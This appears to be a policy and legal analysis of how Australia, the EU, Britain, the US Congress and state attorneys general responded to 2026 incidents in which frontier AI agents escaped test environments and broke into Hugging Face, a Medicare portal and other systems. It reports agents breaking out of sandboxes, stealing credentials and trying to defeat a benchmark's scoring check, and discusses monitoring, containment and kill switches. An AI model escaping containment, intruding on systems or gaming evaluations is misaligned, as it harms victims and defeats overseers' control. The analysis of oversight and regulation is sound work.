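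Government testers can have accidents too, as the incident during the British institute's testing of Mythos 5 showed. Each additional evaluator needs a secure environment and someone responsible for it.

A legal duty to test should therefore come with conditions on how to do it. The summer's incidents suggest at least these:

- Before each series of tests, someone other than the team that built the environment confirms that it has no route to the internet.
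- The testers check that the tasks are solvable, since agents stuck on faulty tasks in OpenAI's benchmark began looking for ways to cheat.
- A separate system records the agents' actions and can shut them down, with staff on call to respond.
- The contract names who must warn outsiders if an agent gets out.

These precautions would take time and money, which would reduce the number of models each team could test. If they added five days to the 30-day test in the example, three teams could test about 31 models a year instead of 36. That reduction is modest and worth accepting to prevent real attacks during testing.

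The EU's July regulation requires outside experts to protect the provider's confidential information, but its articles on access and experts do not set standards for containing the model during a test. They also let the Commission require a provider to switch off logging that could track the evaluators, so that the provider cannot learn what they are testing. But if the model runs on the provider's own computers, switching off this logging could keep the people best placed to notice an escape from seeing it, unless the Commission keeps its own live record.

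Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office has started asking providers of the most advanced models about security, including whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of.

### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

Whether the EU can regulate such tests depends largely on Article 2(8) of the AI Act. The article, as quoted by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release or use. This exclusion is a separate obstacle from the Act's definitions of a model and a provider.

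Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption clearly covers the summer's tests. He told Euronews that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping from them, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official agreed that the EU would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

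The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power, but it is weaker evidence that the Act grants it. Under Article 2(8), the exemption ends when a company puts a model on the market or into service. The article does not mention accidental effects on the market. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks out of a simulation against its developer's wishes fits that definition poorly.

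The Commission has two better arguments. One comes from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would add little. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

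The other argument is that the exemption covers work on a model before its release, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face may already have been on sale. The Next Web identifies GPT-5.6 Sol as one of them. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, and the attack began on 11 July. If that launch included the EU, the exemption would not obviously cover further tests of Sol. OpenAI could reply that the version under test, with its refusals weakened, was a different, unreleased model. The Commission would then have to decide how much a developer can change a model before it becomes a new one.

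That decision would affect far more than break-ins, because companies constantly test modified versions of models they already sell. If each version counted as new, a developer could place almost any dangerous test outside the Act. Treating every version as the existing model would instead bring routine research under the Act.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who publish code or models with their papers may come under the Act, despite its stated commitment not to interfere with research. A university group could have legal duties over a harmless model it shared online, while a company that kept a dangerous prototype to itself might have none. An amendment that ended the exemption whenever a model gained access to an outsider's system would address the company's case but not the university group's.

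### What secret and published tests can prove

The American executive order relies on a classified benchmark, while researchers usually publish theirs. Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training their models on the questions. It also lets officials include attack methods that they know about only from intelligence, and that criminals could use if they were published.

Publication can even affect how the tested model behaves. OpenAI's agents inferred a scoring check from their benchmark's published paper and spent days trying to defeat it. Keeping the scoring method secret might have removed that clue.

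Outsiders cannot check a secret result. If the NSA concluded that a model could disable a power grid, the developer's competitors, customers and most legislators would have to accept that conclusion without seeing the evidence. An unjustified result could keep a harmless model from users or give them false confidence in an unsafe one. Other laboratories can repeat a published test, look for scoring mistakes and see whether a small change in the questions changes the result.

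Neither kind can prove that a model is safe. A successful attack shows that the model can carry it out, but a failed one may mean only that the testers used the wrong prompts or stopped too early. Rare behaviour is easy to miss. In July Anthropic found break-ins in at least six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. If that were the true rate, a new test of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including any break-ins. The rate was presumably higher on machines connected to the internet, so testers could improve their chances by recreating the conditions that led to the break-ins in a closed copy of the real environment.

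OpenAI's proposal would combine the two approaches, since the centre would use classified computers and data while developers published its findings. Khan warns that sharing classified material may be harder than gathering it. She also points out that a company could use broad exceptions for security and trade secrets to remove almost anything from its own reports. She suggests that companies file a complete, confidential version with a regulator and that someone have the power to settle disputes over redactions.

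One workable approach would be for the centre to publish the kind of ability it tested, the number of attempts, the success rate and the threshold for concern, but keep the tasks secret. A second public laboratory with the necessary clearance, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could repeat a sample of the tests and publish whether it got similar results. Customers and legislators would still have to trust two governments about the tasks, but they would no longer have to rely on a single agency for the results as well.

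## New national rules proposed in Australia and the US Congress

Unlike the EU, Australia had no dedicated AI safety law when an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. In November, the Australian government promised to introduce one in 2027. The link between the breach and the promise is unusually direct, but Australia had started work on national AI standards before its ministers knew about the breach.

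### The standards consultation

The Albanese government announced an Office of AI and national AI standards in mid-July. It promised to protect creative workers and set clear rules for data centres, according to *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026).

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) asked the public for views from 18 September to 9 October. Its *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* lists the topics: energy, water, the choice of sites, effects on infrastructure and communities, skills, and which data centres the requirements should cover.

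Frontier safety was a small part of this work. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) listed frontier model safety as a subject alongside power, water and the electricity grid. Part of the consultation paper, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), covers conditions for training AI in Australia and presents such training as good for the country's security and safety. The standards would also complement existing safety priorities, such as a digital duty of care and better privacy safeguards. But the paper focused mainly on how to attract data centres without raising household energy bills or straining water supplies.

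The breach did not prompt the consultation, which opened a day before the prime minister's office heard of the incident. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes documents tabled in parliament showing that OpenAI's email reached Services Australia on 10 September, nine days before the prime minister's office heard. The headline of Pearlman (2026), *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, correctly places the push for safeguards before the breach. After the breach, the debate moved from where companies build data centres to how they control their agents.

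### Early advice from a parliamentary committee

Within weeks of the disclosure, a bipartisan committee that parliament had set up in August proposed specific rules. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarises the early advice the committee sent to Albanese on 12 October. The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Its other recommendations included an immediate review of the protections on government data and a standing parliamentary inquiry into AI.

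An expert who worked inside a company all year would see more than METR's researchers could in six days at OpenAI, including small failures that never became public. But an American company would have to give an outsider chosen by a foreign government access to its most secret work. The condition on training is easier to enforce because Australia controls who builds on its territory. However, it would not cover a model trained in the United States, and an agent can enter an Australian website from anywhere.

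OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee in early October that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. He also said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not.

### The rapid review

The government had commissioned its own review in September. PM&C ran it with the Australian AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI, the government's cyber security officials and Services Australia, whose handling of the incident was in question.

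On 10 November the government released and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The findings appeared later in the full text of PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

The findings criticise both OpenAI and the government. OpenAI had been constructive since its first contact with Services Australia, but the timing and method of that contact were inadequate. The government's procedures were well designed for malicious hacking but not for an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

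This second criticism matters for any reporting law. If OpenAI had sent the same email in August, it would have arrived in the same public inbox, and the same staff would have treated it as a routine software flaw report. The review concludes that technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator need to share information better. Agencies should also replace old technology, keep fewer systems exposed to the internet and move data into secure central environments. These measures would help against a criminal's agent as much as a developer's, and most need no new legislation.

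The recommendations on AI companies start with cooperation. Under recommendation 1, the government would work with OpenAI's Australian Taskforce and explore secondments to frontier developers. Under recommendation 2, it would keep encouraging those developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia, to "maximise leverage" over them.

Secondments would give officials knowledge they now lack, but the government would first need rules on conflicts of interest.

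### What the government has decided

A government that accepts a recommendation to "consider" something commits only to considering it. But on the same day, Albanese made a separate, firmer promise of a law and a regulator to enforce it.

| Proposal | Where it comes from | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A law setting safety and security standards for frontier AI companies | Prime minister's announcement | Promised; bill planned for 2027 |
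| A regulator that can impose significant penalties | Prime minister's announcement | Promised; needs the bill |
| Mandatory notice of incidents | Prime minister's announcement and recommendation 3 | Promised in principle; deadline and definition open |
| Legal protection for companies that report | Recommendation 4 | Government will explore options |
| Criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation | Recommendation 8 | Officials will consider options |
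| A "failure to prevent" offence | Recommendation 8 | Officials will consider options |

The law would apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Bot Mutiny, relaying the Guardian, lists six possible obligations:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
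- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

Accounts differ on how firm this list is. The Guardian reports that the government "would consider" the six obligations, while Xinhua reports that the standards will require at least independent evaluation, security controls and notice of incidents. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, also calls them proposed measures and adds risk assessments. The government has probably settled the general direction but not the legal text.

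Most of the list resembles the laws of California and the EU. The important difference is that the first item explicitly covers development. The EU's exemption for research has left the Commission arguing over whether it can regulate an escape from a test. An Australian law with this wording would cover the test environment from the start, unless parliament added a similar exemption.

If the last item lets the regulator update detailed standards, parliament won't have to amend the law whenever developers find a new way to contain agents. Companies will want limits on that power, such as consultation before each change, because they would otherwise be agreeing to rules that haven't been written yet.

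Enforcement is harder because frontier developers do most of their training abroad, and an Australian regulator cannot easily inspect a computer in Texas or collect a fine from a company with no Australian assets. It has more influence over a company that sells to Australian customers or wants to build a data centre in Australia, which is the reason for the "leverage" in recommendation 2. But companies have leverage too. The consultation paper says Australia "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment", so companies could threaten to build elsewhere if they found the safety conditions too strict.

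### Deadlines and protection for reports

Recommendation 3 concerns mandatory, time-bound safety reporting, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Such a duty would be broader than California's or the EU's, because an agent's misbehaviour could be reportable even if it caused no injury or damage. It would probably cover events like the posts on the German wiki and the false visa applications.

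But "misaligned" can describe almost any behaviour a developer did not intend, from breaking into a server to flattering a user. A workable law would need a threshold, such as the one in the US agencies' definition of a control incident, which covers only significant actions that breach the operator's limits.

Australia can base its reporting deadlines on its existing critical infrastructure law. Operators must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects an essential service, and generally within 72 hours if the effect is smaller. This duty applies to the organisation under attack, so a new law would have to place a similar duty on the AI developer.

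OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, according to Information Age. A 72-hour limit would therefore have required the company to notify the government by 15 August, 26 days before it sent its email. That would still have been about eight weeks after the agent entered the portal, so the law would also need to require regular checks of agents' logs.

Recommendation 4 covers near misses as well as incidents, and addresses companies' fear of incriminating themselves. One option is to protect disclosures in a way "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". Under those rules, the Australian Signals Directorate and the National Cyber Security Coordinator can use information that a hacked organisation gives them to respond to the attack, but generally cannot use it to pursue the organisation for breaking a regulation. The organisation does not get immunity,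 because a regulator can still obtain the same facts with its own powers, and the police can still investigate a crime.

### The "failure to prevent" offence

The limits of that protection would matter more if Australia created a new crime for AI developers. Recommendation 8 puts the Attorney-General's Department in charge of considering options, with advice from Home Affairs, the federal police and others. One option is to criminalise egregious breaches of AI regulation. Another is a standalone offence for a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The government could adopt either, both or neither.

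According to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, no other country has legislated liability on those terms. Australia already uses the same legal technique against foreign bribery, however. Since September 2024, an Australian company has committed an offence if an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors do not have to show that a director knew about the bribe.

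A trial under an AI version might proceed like this:

1. Prosecutors prove that the model engaged in harmful conduct, such as entering a government database without permission.
2. They prove that the company was responsible for developing the model.
3. The court decides whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

All of this is harder for harm caused by a model than for bribery. Bribery is already a crime committed by a person, but a model cannot be guilty of a crime, so parliament would have to define "harmful conduct". Responsibility may also be divided if one company trains a model, a second modifies it and a third connects it to the tools that caused the harm.

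Parliament must also decide who bears the burden of proof. The released wording makes failure to take reasonable steps part of the offence, so prosecutors would normally have to prove it. The bribery law instead requires the company to prove that its procedures were adequate. That approach suits AI better in one respect, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about its training and monitoring. But it is a heavy burden to impose before anyone has agreed what counts as adequate containment. Parliament could reduce the unfairness by first publishing minimum precautions and treating compliance with them as strong evidence of reasonable care.

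The Medicare breach would have been a difficult first case under the proposed laws. Prosecutors could have pointed out that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and that OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the intrusion. OpenAI could have replied that it discovered the intrusion through its own review of billions of runs. The Guardian reported that the company will not face criminal penalties. When reporters asked whether the incident would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

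Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are too wealthy for fines to deter them. The "failure to prevent" offence would not do this on its own, because it is aimed at companies, which a court can fine but not imprison. A conviction could still damage a company's reputation and its chances of winning government contracts more than a civil penalty would. To make executives criminally liable, the government would have to write a separate offence for individuals or extend the one for egregious breaches.

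The offence could also discourage the reporting that recommendations 3 and 4 are meant to encourage. A company that had just found an intrusion would have to ask its lawyers whether reporting it could trigger a criminal investigation. Legislators could ease this conflict by counting prompt notice as one of the reasonable steps, so that a company that warned Services Australia on the first day would strengthen its defence. This would help most when the harm was still growing, since a warning cannot prevent damage already done.

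### A committee report in Britain

Members of the British parliament have drawn similar conclusions from the incidents. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report's summary says that recent incidents have damaged trust in AI, and cites agents that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

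The committee identifies ten gaps in British rules. Several match the Australian proposals, including independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, and liability and redress. The gap most closely related to the summer's failures, which mostly happened before release, concerns controls on training and internal deployment, including "enforceable containment".

Other items on the list go beyond the Australian plans. Britain has no statutory power to demand access to a model, so its AI Security Institute depends on developers' consent. This became more awkward in September, after reports that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from the institute. The committee also says Britain lacks a "power to stop" and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. It believes whistleblowers need protection too. An employee who knew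 that agents had compromised an internal system could then warn an official without waiting for the company to decide whether the event was reportable.

The report does not commit the government to anything. Ministers normally reply to a committee within two months, so a response is due around mid-January 2027.

### Bills in Congress

American legislators have also proposed national rules, but Congress has not enacted a general law for frontier developers. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it has to go through committee again.

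The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, provides for accredited auditors, meaning that a recognised body decides who is competent and independent enough to audit. The White House accord also calls for external auditors but sets no regulatory requirements, so a signatory could hire a firm with little experience of frontier models.

An emergency shutdown is a promising safeguard against runaway agents because once the developer cuts off the model, the agent gets no new commands, even if it was working on someone else's server. Ordinary programs that the agent had already installed there would keep running, so the victim would still have to find and remove them.

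A shutdown would not stop copies of the model running on stolen or published weights. It also depends on the developer recognising how serious a problem is, and OpenAI resumed training soon after its agents compromised its package store. A useful audit would therefore check whether the switch works, who must use it and on what evidence, and who can approve a restart.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the much more radical Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

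A ban on developing a system applies before release, so it could reach the internal prototypes that most laws don't cover. Its effect depends almost entirely on how broadly the precursor traits are defined. A broad definition would prohibit ordinary research on models that companies already sell, as Reason's title suggests, while a narrow one would still let a company train agents capable of breaking into a hospital. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent, and better containment and monitoring might have stopped them with far less disruption than a general pause.

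Casar has since called a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Legislators would have to distinguish a model that helps an engineer write training software from one that improves itself. The companies subject to the ban already use AI to write much of their software.

### One national rule or many state rules

A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override state AI laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also expressly prohibit states from regulating a subject. Lawyers call this preemption. A president cannot preempt state laws by executive order. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a state law remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress preempts it.

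Earlier attempts at preemption met strong opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their frontier laws, so a new preemption law would remove existing duties as well as prevent future ones.

Supporters of preemption want one national rule instead of up to fifty state rules. Developers train a model once for the whole country because training a different one for each state would be impractical. A strict rule in California can therefore limit which models people in Texas can use, even though they have no vote in California. Complying with separate state laws also costs money, which burdens small companies most.

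For frontier models, however, the case for preemption so far rests mostly on laws that states might pass in the future. Only three states have frontier-model laws now, and their definitions are nearly identical. A developer could meet all three reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or sooner if lives were at risk. Illinois's audits and the disclosure statements in Illinois and New York add work, but the large developers they apply to have the resources to do it. The case for preemption will become stronger if other states adopt rules that contradict these, for example by requiring a company to publish test results that another state lets it keep secret.

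Security officials have a better reason to want a federal system for incident reports. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in California might use a server in Virginia to attack a bank in New York. A state disaster agency cannot easily warn every organisation at risk, while a federal agency can compare the attack with others across the country. But a federal reporting duty doesn't require removing state reporting duties, and it doesn't justify removing state rules on published safety frameworks, which serve a different purpose.

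California's SB 53 already contains a less drastic solution, which allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then meet its state reporting duty by following the federal standard. If other states copied this provision, companies could follow one standard across the country, and the state duties would still apply if the federal system was delayed or ended.

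The danger of preemption is largely in its timing. Incident reporting could face the same gap that Khan feared in federal testing. If Congress displaced state reporting duties on 1 July 2027 and told an agency to write a federal rule, the agency might take anywhere from one year to four and a half years. CISA had spent about four and a half years on its rule for critical infrastructure by September 2026 and still had not finished it.

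| How Congress treats state reporting duties | Time without any duty if the federal rule takes 1 year | Time without any duty if it takes 4½ years |
|---|---|---|
| Removes them at once, permanently | 1 year | 4½ years |
| Removes them at once, for three years | 1 year | 3 years, after which state duties return |
| Removes them only when the federal duty begins | None | None |
| Keeps them and adds a federal minimum | None | None |

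A temporary measure is therefore safer than a permanent one if the agency is slow, but it does not prevent a gap. Congress could also extend the measure past its planned expiry date. States that expected to regain their powers in 2030 might have disbanded the offices that received reports and would need time to rebuild them.

Conditional preemption would give industry the single rule it wants without leaving a gap between state and federal duties. State duties would continue until the federal duty was in force, the responsible agency had funding and staff, and companies had somewhere to send their reports. Developers would then have a reason to help the agency finish its rule, since delay would prolong the state laws they wanted to replace. If preemption came first, a developer that disliked both sets of rules would benefit from delaying the federal rule.

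The wording of the clause matters as much as the date. A law that displaced only state deadlines for reporting AI incidents would leave most of SB 53 intact. One that displaced every state law "relating to" frontier AI could also remove safety frameworks, audits and whistleblower protections, and might lead to years of litigation over whether it covered negligence and consumer protection claims. To replace the state deadlines, Congress would need to supply one federal reporting rule, but a broad clause would leave much more to replace, including the public's means of checking companies' promises.

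## Investigations and lawsuits under existing law

While legislators debated new rules, state attorneys general pursued OpenAI under laws that long predate frontier AI. Every US state bans deceptive business practices for any product, and attorneys general can demand documents before deciding whether to sue. The first group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI less than two weeks after the company identified the Hugging Face attackers as its own agents.

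### From a letter to a lawsuit

On 3 August, 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* reports that they wrote that the company "may have violated State and federal law, including consumer protection and data-privacy statutes". Such a letter warns a company that a lawsuit is likely, and a court can penalise the company if it then destroys evidence. The letter does not oblige the company to hand anything over.

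The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* alleges that an experimental model, running without adequate safeguards or oversight, gained unauthorised access to several networks, the last of which was Hugging Face's. It also says that OpenAI "released" this model in July, although the most capable model in the attack was an unreleased prototype. The error matters because consumer protection law mostly concerns what a company sells and what it tells people. A prototype has no customers, so the states have a better case if they focus on OpenAI's public statements about its testing.

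Alabama's attorney general followed up on 20 August with a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents, data and information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September. He served a subpoena covering "incidents", in the plural, on 30 September, six days after news of the Medicare breach.

Unlike most of his colleagues, Bonta could also draw on a binding agreement with OpenAI. He had cleared the company's corporate restructuring in 2025 after it signed the agreement, which included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. One commitment was to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security. If the committee never reviewed the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, Bonta might be able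 to claim a breach without proving that anyone was deceived.

| Action | Law relied on | Conduct alleged or under investigation | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 attorneys general, 3 August | State and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy | Running an experimental model without adequate safeguards or oversight | No public reply known |
| Alabama's subpoena, 20 August | Probably the state's consumer protection law, since the subpoena followed up the letter | The Hugging Face breach | No public reply known |
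| California's subpoena, 30 September | Bonta had named consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law | Incidents involving OpenAI and its models | By California's account, public material and a few dozen redacted communications |
| California's suit, 16 November | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law | Misleading the public, and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring | The suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified |

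### California's case

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his press release announcing the suit, accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public". The case involves two laws, roughly one for each accusation.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately removed protections from the models and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in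 its own Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

Under this law, the state has to show that the statements were likely to mislead the public. It does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, which also holds large developers to their published promises. The older law has the advantage of covering misleading statements in general, so the state can use it without arguing over whether the attack posed a catastrophic risk.

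A public nuisance is a condition that interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people at once, such as a polluted river. California argues that any computer connected to the internet could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents, and that the public should not have to pay for protection from the company's experiments. If the court agrees, it can order OpenAI to remove the danger.

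The nuisance claim is harder to win than the deception claim. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld much of a nuisance judgment against paint makers that had promoted lead paint while knowing it was dangerous. Under that precedent, what OpenAI knew is important, and the complaint accuses the company of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards. But the lead paint was already in many homes, while the known attacks affected a limited number of organisations. OpenAI can argue that a risk to everyone else does not yet amount to interference with them.

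The state argues that the danger continues. It lists attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases, and one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. It also says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though that figure does not show how serious the cases were. Dempsey cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents across the leading laboratories, so the totals depend on what each source counts.

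The state's account also conflicts with OpenAI's on how the company learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The lawsuit could settle the question, because each side can demand the other's internal records and question witnesses under oath.

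OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company takes misalignment seriously and has cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. The company also says it has improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

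The state disputes the claim of cooperation and says OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this charge as central to the case. Pusateri's point about other laboratories is stronger. Anthropic, Google and Meta also had incidents during tests. According to Johnson, METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Common practice could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable, but it would be a poor defence to the deception claim if OpenAI had promised the public stronger precautions than it took.

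### What California could win

Barmann reports that the state is seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not list them. According to Headwaters Wire, the state is seeking an injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance, disgorgement (giving up money gained through unlawful conduct) and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. Hugging Face would have to bring its own suit to recover its losses.

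The penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the maximum is 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If the court counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the agents took in the Hugging Face attack, the maximum would be $88 million. In misleading advertising cases, California courts have sometimes counted each person who received the false statement. A million recipients would bring the maximum to $5 billion, although a judge would also weigh the seriousness of the conduct and the defendants' ability to pay.

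An injunction would do more for security than a penalty. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire, and the company chose both dates. A court could require specific containment and monitoring before such training continued, and could punish a breach as contempt. A judge would need expert help to write those conditions, and an appeal could delay them.

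Florida used several of the same legal theories before the break-ins became public. On 1 June it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, a product in public use, for deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) notes that the suit also names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. California is testing whether similar law also covers experiments on models that nobody outside the company was meant to use.

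### Computer-crime law and uninstructed agents

If a person had broken into Hugging Face and taken its data, prosecutors would have had a simple case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. One of its central offences is to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The agents' attack fits most of this definition:

1. Hugging Face's systems are connected to the internet, so the Act protects them.
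2. The agents had no authorisation to enter.
3. They obtained datasets and credentials.
4. Someone must have intended the unauthorised access, and no OpenAI employee is known to have done so.

Prosecutors cannot charge the model or treat its aims as a guilty mind. The Act has one offence for damage caused recklessly and another for damage caused without any particular intent, but both require intentional access. California's computer-crime statute mostly requires a person to act "knowingly".

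One way prosecutors could try to attribute the agents' conduct to the company is through a federal law under which a person who "willfully causes" someone else to carry out a criminal act is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. A criminal who uses an unwitting courier, for example, is still liable. But OpenAI had given its agents a benchmark to complete and had not sent them to Hugging Face.

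Courts also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if a defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's staff knew by 6 July that agents had compromised the company's package store, and they resumed training. That is evidence of carelessness, perhaps even recklessness, about the risk of another escape, but it does not show that anyone suspected the agents were inside Hugging Face and avoided confirming it. A prosecution would probably fail on the known facts.

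Anthropic's case differs slightly because its staff did instruct models to break into a company. They believed the company was fictional and the machines were offline, so they did not intend to enter a real system without permission. For both companies, the answer could change if a manager saw agents inside someone else's system and let them continue, because a person would then know about the access and be able to stop it.

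President Trump's June order does not remove this obstacle. Section 4, printed in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the laws on identity fraud (18 U.S.C. 1028), computer crime (1030) and wire fraud (1343), along with other applicable criminal laws, against people who use AI to illegally access or damage a computer, or to further another crime during such access. This includes using AI agents to unlawfully obtain data that someone later uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

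A thief who tells an agent to steal a bank's customer records is the easier case, because he supplies the intent and the agent is a tool, much like ordinary hacking software. The case is harder when a salesman asks an agent to find a competitor's prices and the agent guesses a password to get the file. He probably has not committed the federal offence if he did not expect this, but he probably has if he sees the guessed password in the log and then tells the agent to fetch next month's prices as well. The order can direct prosecutors' time to such cases, but only Congress can change what they must prove.

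Victims have similar difficulty with the Act. It lets some of them sue, but it excludes claims for negligent software design, and a victim would still have to show that someone intended the access. An ordinary negligence claim would suit Hugging Face better because it depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Australia's possible "failure to prevent" offence would apply a similar test in criminal law.

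### The Commission's questions

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to impose fines for negligent as well as intentional infringements. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, as saying that answering requests for information would become mandatory in August.

The Commission first used the new powers within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen did not say which companies received the demands.

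In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests from the AI Office. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. In speeches that month, Virkkunen said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

Stanciuc writes that the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the breaches and whether these had affected any EU-based organisation. The location of any victims could affect the Commission's jurisdiction, since a European victim would strengthen its argument that the Act covers escapes from testing.

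On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. It could open them in December or leave the decision until January. As of 6 December, it had opened neither investigation. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If it opens proceedings, it must give each company its preliminary findings and a chance to answer before imposing a fine.

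### The maximum fine

For a provider of general-purpose models, the highest possible fine is

maximum fine = the larger of 3% × annual worldwide turnover and €15 million.

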